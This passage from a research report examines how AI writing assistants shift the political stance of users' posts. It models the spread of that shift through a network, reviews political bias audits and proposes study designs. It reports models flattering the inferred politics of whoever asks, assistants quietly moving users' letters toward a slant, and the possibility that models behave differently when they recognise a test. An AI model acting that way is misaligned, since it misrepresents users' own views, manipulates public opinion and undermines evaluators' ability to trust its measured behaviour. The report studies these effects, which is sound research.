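The shift has to be averaged over assisted texts rather than over topics. For example, two topics might be equally popular, but on the first, half the posts are assisted and the assistant shifts them by 4 points, while on the second, a tenth are assisted and the assistant doesn't shift them. Averaging the two topics gives an assisted share of 30 per cent and a shift of 2 points, which multiply to 0.6 points. The correct figure is (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) / 2 = 1.0 point. The first estimate is too low because people use the assistant more on the topic where it shifts posts more.

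The shift in the posts people read may differ from the shift in the posts people write. If the assistant shifts assisted posts on a topic by 2 points, and those posts are 30 per cent of all posts but get 45 per cent of the views, the average post that somebody reads has shifted by 0.9 points. A platform can calculate this from its logs, but outsiders usually cannot tell which posts are assisted.

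This sum covers only the written record and leaves out any change in what people believe. It also assumes that people would have written the same unaided texts if nobody had used the assistant. This assumption fails once users read and respond to one another's posts.

### The assistant as an extra neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues model this process by adding an assistant to a standard model of how opinions spread, which Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an initial opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, they update it:

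new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average stance of the posts they read.

The weight λ measures how stubborn people are. At λ = 1 they never change their opinions, and at λ = 0 their opinions depend entirely on what they read.

Without an assistant, a post's stance is its author's current opinion, x. With one, it is mx + (1 − m)v, the straight line from earlier, with slope m and neutral point v. Putting this into the update gives

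new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ)m × others' average opinion + (1 − λ)(1 − m)v.

The last term has the same effect as one more acquaintance whose opinion stays at v whatever others think. The team calls the assistant an "invisible neighbor". With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, people give a weight of 0.30 to their initial opinion, 0.63 to other people's opinions and 0.07 to the assistant's.

Seven per cent is small, but it applies in every round, so the effect accumulates. Suppose everybody starts at 0.5 and the neutral point is 0.7. One pass through the assistant moves a text by (1 − 0.9) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02. In the first round, people therefore read posts at 0.52 and move to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514. Their next posts start from 0.514, and the assistant moves them to about 0.533. Opinions reach 0.523 after the second round and 0.528 after the third.

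The process stops when the new opinion equals the old one. Solving for that point gives

x = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)v] / [1 − (1 − λ)m],

where x₀ is the initial opinion. Here that is 0.199 / 0.37 = 0.538, a shift of 0.038. If people give only a weight of 0.1 to their initial opinion, the answer is 0.113 / 0.19 = 0.595, a shift of 0.095.

| Weight on initial opinion (λ) | Final shift in opinion | Multiple of the one-pass shift |
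|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.038 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.008 | 0.4 |

So the network amplifies the assistant's shift only if people are fairly easy to influence. With m = 0.9, λ has to be below about 0.47. If λ were zero, everyone would end up at 0.7 however weak the assistant's influence was, and the strength of that influence would affect only how long it took.

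### Which assumptions matter

Stubbornness matters most, and nobody has measured λ for the users of a platform. Its value probably varies by topic, because people hold firmer views on abortion than on a local planning dispute.

The example also assumes that everyone uses the assistant for every post. If 30 per cent of posts are assisted and everybody reads the same mix, the final shift is 0.013 with λ = 0.3 and 0.043 with λ = 0.1. The second figure is nearly half the full effect, so multiplying the full effect by the share of assisted posts would underestimate the shift.

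The model also assumes that opinions have time to settle. With λ = 0.3, they cover 90 per cent of the final shift in about 5 rounds, and with λ = 0.1 in about 11. A round has no set length in the model and could be a day or a year. If an election or a war changes people's views in the meantime, opinions may never get near the final value.

People in the model also learn about the topic only from one another's posts, and they take each post at face value. Real users also watch the news and talk to friends, neither of which involves the assistant, and some discount prose that sounds like AI. These differences would weaken the effect. But the model has no separate term for how writing a post changes the writer's own opinion, which the autocomplete experiments suggest could strengthen the effect.

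The multiples in the table hold for networks in which everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a less uniform case, using part of the real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections, and the curved relationships they had fitted to gemma-3-12b-it's edits. When 60 per cent of users had the model edit their posts about abortion, average opinion moved in favour by up to 8.9 times the one-pass shift, the highest result across a range of settings for stubbornness and initial opinion. The ratio can also be large because the one-pass shift is small, as it is when a population starts close to the assistant's neutral point.

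The Friedkin–Johnsen model has some support from experiments with human groups, but the version that includes an assistant has not yet been tested on real users. The team proposes a large study on a live platform, which would need careful design.

### When the unaided group reads assisted posts

Suppose a platform gives the assistant to a random half of its users and everyone reads everyone else's posts. In the example with λ = 0.3, all users move from 0.500 to 0.521, including those without the assistant, because they all read the same mixture of posts. A survey would find no difference in opinion between the two halves, so the platform might conclude that the assistant has no effect on beliefs, even though giving it to everyone would shift beliefs by 0.038.

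Comparing the texts would be misleading too. Posts by users with the assistant would average 0.018 higher than posts by users without it. But if everyone had it, posts would settle at 0.554 instead of 0.500, a difference three times as large. The comparison measures only the effect of the latest edit, not the accumulated change in what people wanted to say.

Assigning whole communities solves much of this problem. A community could be a town, a school or a forum, as long as its members mostly read one another. Researchers give the assistant to everyone in some communities and to no one in the others, then survey random samples in both, including people who never post. This works less well the more people read from communities in the other condition.

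| Design (true effect on opinion 0.038) | Difference the survey would find |
|---|---|
| Individuals assigned at random, everyone reads everyone | 0 |
| Communities assigned, 20 per cent of reading from the other condition | 0.013 |
| Communities assigned, 5 per cent of reading from the other condition | 0.028 |
| Communities assigned, no reading across | 0.038 |

Even a modest flow of opinions between communities distorts the comparison a lot, because those opinions then spread within the community that picked them up. Researchers should therefore choose communities by who reads whom. Towns may be a poor choice if their residents all follow the same national accounts.

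Assigning whole communities reduces precision more than assigning small discussion groups does. With 1,000 people surveyed per community and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so the study needs 11 times as many people as one that could assign individuals. Surveying 50 people in each of many communities is far more efficient, with a design effect of about 1.5.

A study can also give the assistant to only half the members of some communities, then compare the members without it to people in communities where no one has it. In the example, the members without it would be at 0.521 and the people in the other communities at 0.500. The gap of 0.021 is what people absorbed from their neighbours' assisted posts. The study has to run long enough for opinions to spread, which may take months.

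The experiment also has to start from today's opinions. If assistants have already changed what people think, the communities without an assistant start from those changed opinions, and the experiment measures only the effect of further use.

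## Comparing the estimate with existing bias audits

A bias audit gives a model prompts and scores the political or social slant of its output. Audits are much quicker than giving an assistant to whole communities and waiting for opinions to spread, which can take months, and much of the evidence on the politics of AI models comes from them. But few audits compare the output with what a person would have written alone, so their scores usually don't measure directional shifts.

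| Kind of audit | What researchers vary | What they score | Does a user take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | The question, and sometimes who seems to be asking | The answer the model picks | No |
| Realistic writing request | Issue, side and wording | Stance of the text | No |
| Editing test | The original text | Change in stance | No, but people wrote the originals |
| Test of a deployed feature | The input and the feature's instructions | Stance of the output | No |
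| Company even-handedness test | The political side of the request | Balance and helpfulness of the answers | No |
| Experiment on users' views | Whether people discuss the issue with a model | Change in opinion | Yes |

Only the editing tests and the experiments on users make a before-and-after comparison. The other audits score a model's output by itself or compare its output for one side with its output for the other.

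### Questionnaires and the person asking

Many audits give a model a political questionnaire written for people, and usually place the leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether that result depends on who seems to be asking. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, for which Democrats' and Republicans' answers were available. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave 30,990 responses in April 2026.

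When the asker gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, 70 to 77 per cent of their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the team began each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

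The models also described the likely questioner when none was identified, and 94 per cent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent for an avowed progressive.

Models adjust their answers to whoever appears to be asking, much as survey respondents adjust theirs to the interviewer. If every question in an audit appears to come from the same person, auditors cannot separate the model's own lean from its adaptation to that person, however many questions they ask. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore recommend varying the asker's identity.

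Their explanation is plausible but not proven. The phrase "As a conservative Republican" could also work as an instruction to answer like one. The team argues against this reading because the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas a model with firm views should shift less. But a model following the instruction would also move further right if it started further left. With only six models, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

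The models' default left lean also barely changed when the asker posed as other ordinary people. On the 30 most partisan questions, posing as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers by at most 0.035 on the team's distance measure, compared with 0.47 for posing as a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, posing as a retiree should have moved the answers more.

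For a writing assistant, the size of the adaptation matters more than its cause, because users reveal their politics in what they type. An assistant that adapts to each user's politics could look strongly left-wing on a questionnaire but hardly shift the opinions in its users' texts.

Questionnaires can have simpler faults too. By the team's count, 36 of the Political Compass statements are right-wing and 20 are left-wing. A model that tends slightly to agree with any statement would therefore score further to the right, whatever its politics.

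### Realistic writing requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with the kind of request people actually make. (Paul Röttger also led the writing experiment with 1,501 Britons.) Its 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" an issue, come from 1.77 million opening messages in five collections of real chats. Each issue has neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", so the full set has 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

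The team put about a quarter of these to eight models, five times each. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, then rated every answer, including its own, on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. For each model, at least half of the answers to the neutral versions received the same rating on more than 70 per cent of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the shared rating was for or against rather than neutral.

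The models usually argued the side a prompt requested, but often included points for the other side. On 77 issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's favourable texts also mentioned drawbacks, and on 86 issues, most of its critical texts also mentioned benefits. It wrote wholly critical texts on request less often for issues it favoured more one-sidedly by default.

The models were also very similar to one another. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of stance) to 1 (completely different), no two models differed by more than about 0.02 on average. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which the Chinese model Qwen was less critical. Comparing the models with one another would therefore miss most of their lean, just as it would miss any shift they have in common.

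Röttger and colleagues compared the IssueBench results with the opinions of American voters on 20 issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics. The models date from November 2024, so the figures are now historical.

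However, voters' opinions cannot replace unaided text. The prompt "write a blog about AI regulation" doesn't show whether the user is for or against regulation. The assistant from earlier has a slope of 0.8 and a neutral point of 0.6. If a request with no opinion counts as 0.5, the text comes out at 0.52, and an audit would report a slight lean in favour. That would be right for users who state no opinion, but users who average 0.8 would shift by −0.04, which is in the opposite direction.

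### How the wording changes the result

In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (August 2026), Chalkidis extended IssueBench to two newer models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, and questioned the benchmark's use of templates. A phrase that fits into every template can itself express a stance. For example, the neutral phrase for the war in Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which arguably already sides against Russia.

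Chalkidis wrote 2,700 templated prompts on six subjects and had Claude Opus 4.8 write 2,700 free-form ones, guided by real examples. Three people then judged which prompts a real user was most likely to have typed. They put a real prompt first 39 per cent of the time, a free-form one 36 per cent and a templated one 25 per cent. Three language models picked out the templated prompts even more sharply. That is a concern because a model that recognises a test may respond differently than it would to a user, though Chalkidis did not check whether this happens.

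On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 from the midpoint when the prompts used templates and 0.07 when they were free-form. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of the difference. When asked to write a text about climate change, the model leaned towards urgent action by 1.56 with templates and 0.06 with free-form prompts.

This does not show that IssueBench exaggerated by as much, since Chalkidis chose the phrases for the templates and many of IssueBench's own are plainer. The free-form prompts may also understate the bias, because Chalkidis asked for neutral, even-handed prompts, which invite balanced answers. Survey researchers have never found a perfectly neutral way to word a question either, so it is sensible to use several wordings and report the spread of results.

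Testing only neutral requests can also miss a lean that appears when users take sides. The table gives GPT 5.4 mini's scores for free-form writing requests on four of the subjects. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average for a group of users split evenly between the two sides.

| Subject (negative side / positive side) | Neutral request | Request for the negative side | Request for the positive side | Average of the two sides |
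|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (urgent / less urgent) | −0.06 | −1.98 | +1.00 | −0.49 |
| Immigration (expand / restrict) | 0.00 | −1.82 | +0.85 | −0.49 |
| Israel and Palestine (pro-Israel / pro-Palestinian) | 0.00 | −1.02 | +1.67 | +0.33 |
| War with Iran (pro-US and Israel / pro-Iran) | 0.00 | −1.10 | +1.38 | +0.14 |

On climate change, the model wrote an almost entirely one-sided text for people who wanted urgent action and a much milder one for people who did not. The neutral score of −0.06 does not reflect this imbalance. The requests could have caused part of it, although Chalkidis told the model that wrote them to make both sides equally strong. Scoring the stance of the requests as well as the answers would show whether they did, and would bring the audit much closer to measuring a directional shift.

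### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
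| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and the other two models without, and it reports that system prompts can noticeably affect the result. It also used its own model, Claude, as the grader, though GPT-5's even-handedness grades matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

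Anthropic has kept running the test on newer models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness, and brought up opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, also has a section on political even-handedness.

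Anthropic treats a higher rate of opposing perspectives as an improvement, while IssueBench treats it as a distortion when the user has asked for one side. Anthropic's view seems reasonable for a chatbot answering questions. But a resident who wants a letter against a bike lane has not asked for the case in favour, and a writing assistant that adds it makes the letter more neutral.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly worded liberal to strongly worded conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The amplification measure is relevant to writing because amplifying a user's view exaggerates it. But the test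 counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user did not ask for it, which exempts much of what a writing assistant does.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the grader to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased.

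Neither company's headline score measures the direction of bias. Llama's 66 per cent does not indicate which side got the worse help. A model could also get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally thorough essays for both sides, even if it moved each essay 5 points to the left.

Another approach is to ask users how slanted the answers seem. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-wing slant in popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral. Such ratings show which models people trust, but they measure influence poorly, since few people in the autocomplete experiments noticed that their assistant was biased.

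### Do audits predict the shift?

An audit score could predict a directional shift well even if it doesn't measure one. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked this for stated opinions by having the models write a statement on each topic, scoring its stance, and comparing the score with the average shift when the same models edited people's posts.

The correlation between stated opinions and shifts was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17 per cent of the variation in the shifts (0.41²). Using them to predict a shift would reduce the typical error by only 9 per cent, since √(1 − 0.41²) = 0.91.

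The two measures gave opposite results on atheism. When asked for their views, the models favoured atheism, but their edits tended to move posts against it. One possible reason is that polishing a post removes mockery of religion, and the milder version scores as less atheist. Nobody has tested this, but it illustrates how an edit can shift a text for reasons that have little to do with the model's stated view.

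The correlation of 0.41 is uncertain because the team's chart has only 30 points, one for each of five models on six topics. If the points were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.06 to 0.67, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because the models behave alike on each topic. Errors in scoring stance also tend to lower a correlation. Still, the result does not support using stated opinions as a substitute for measuring edits.

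Other audits may predict the shift more accurately than tests of a model's opinions do. A test in which the model writes essays for both sides, for example, is closer to writing assistance. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison with IssueBench scores or even-handedness scores instead of stated opinions, and with a user experiment instead of automatic edits.

### Testing the feature people actually use

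Even an excellent audit of a model can miss what a company adds to it. Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit of X's "Explain this post" feature shows how to look for these additions. X publishes the instructions it gives Grok, so the team could reproduce the feature through the developer interface, with web search switched on. They ran Grok five times on each of the 78 abortion posts, and it produced three claims per run, for a total of 1,170.

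For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority were supportive and only 4 per cent were opposed. To find the cause, the team removed each of the feature's four guidelines in turn. The guideline about challenging mainstream narratives accounted for 20 points of the 24-point gap in support mentioned earlier, with an interval from 11 to 28. No other guideline significantly increased the slant.

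An audit of Grok without these instructions would have missed most of the slant. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 with its ordinary system prompt was among the most even-handed models. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different versions of Grok doing different jobs. But only a test of the feature itself measures the slant that X users see.

The X audit covers only one topic and 78 posts, and a copy run through the developer interface may differ from the live product. Most companies also publish less than X does. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law leaves a gap. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their evaluations, but it is unclear whether they must test for nudges to opinion. The Digital Services Act is somewhat more useful to researchers, since it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to give vetted researchers access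 to data for studying systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic debate.

### Which shifts are objectionable?

The size of a shift does not show whether the shift is bad. IssueBench includes 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which hardly anyone wants a model to be neutral. On contested issues, people who disagree about a policy will usually disagree about whether a shift towards it is welcome.

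Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid that argument in *DeliberationBench* by judging how opinions change instead of where they end up. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the original questions again. People on opposite sides of an issue may agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

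The team took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects from tax to the behaviour of chatbots. In a new experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on some of the proposals and then chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

After a chat, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for those about chatbots). The team found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, although that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier. The six models had similar effects, and no difference between them remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

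The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots are more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

As a standard, the comparison has some weaknesses, most of which the team acknowledges. The results of a deliberative poll can depend on who writes its briefings. Polls also go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. A chatbot that gave people better information than the poll did could look worse for it. And a correlation across 65 proposals can be positive even if a model shifts opinions strongly in the opposite direction on a few of them, so large departures should be examined individually.

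A more basic problem for a writing assistant is that people who ask for help with a letter expect the letter to say what they think, whereas people who discuss a proposal with a chatbot expect to hear arguments. A letter that moves towards the view they would hold after a weekend of deliberation still misreports the view they hold now. A better test is whether the writer would accept the change if they saw it plainly. Writers would usually accept the correction of a false statistic or the removal of an insult, but not an edit that turned "the perks do not outweigh the cons" into its opposite.

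Researchers could measure how much of the shift writers reject once they can see it. They would ask for the writer's opinion first, then produce the assisted text, point out where its position differs from the writer's, and offer to restore the original position. If the average shift is 2.0 points before this step and 0.5 after it, writers have rejected 1.5 points of the shift.

Individual consent does not settle everything, because if millions of writers each accept a small change in the same direction, public debate moves in a way few of them would have chosen. This seems worse when a company introduced the slant deliberately than when it failed to notice it, and worse still when the company profits. Hewitt and colleagues also describe shifts that benefit the model's maker as especially concerning.

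### Letting audits choose the topics

Audits can cover more issues than user experiments. IssueBench covers 212 issues, whereas Röttger's writing experiment covered 100 propositions and needed more than 10,000 readers. An audit is also easy to repeat, so a company can run it on every new version, even before release. Researchers can also remove one instruction at a time, as they did with Grok. A user experiment would need a separate group of people for each instruction.

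It therefore makes sense to use audits to choose the topics and a user experiment to estimate the shift:

1. Group the requests that users actually make into topics, and record how common each topic is.
2. Audit the deployed assistant on every topic, with drafts and requests from both sides, several wordings, and users who seem to have different politics. Keep the sign of every score.
3. Divide the topics into those with a large apparent slant and the rest, and draw a random sample from each group.
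4. Randomly assign users to write on the sampled topics with or without the assistant.
5. Weight the results so that each group of topics counts in proportion to its real size.
6. Rerun the audit after every update, and repeat the experiment when the scores change noticeably.

Testing only the topics with a large apparent slant would overstate the average shift. Suppose there are 200 equally common topics and the audit flags 40 of them for a large slant. If the true shift averages 5 points on the flagged topics and 1 point on the others, the overall average is (40 × 5 + 160 × 1) / 200 = 1.8 points. An experiment on flagged topics alone would give an average of 5. An experiment on 24 flagged and 16 other topics would give 3.4 unweighted, or 1.8 if each group is weighted by its share of the 200 topics. Testing unflagged topics also reveals slants that the audit missed.

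Audit scores can also make the estimate more precise. The experiment shows how the scores relate to the measured shifts on the sampled topics, and that relationship helps predict the shifts on the rest. If scores and shifts are roughly linearly related, with a correlation of r, using the scores removes a share r² of the variance that comes from sampling topics. With r = 0.41, an experiment on 20 topics is as precise in this respect as one on 24 topics without an audit. With r = 0.8, it is as precise as one on 56. An audit that imitates how people use the assistant therefore improves precision much more than one that asks for the model's opinions.

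An unchanged audit score after an update is some evidence that the shift hasn't changed either, but with a correlation as low as 0.41, the shift could still have changed a good deal. Companies should also repeat the user experiment at fixed intervals, even when the audit score hasn't changed. Each repetition provides new pairs of audit scores and measured shifts, which show whether the audit is still a useful predictor.
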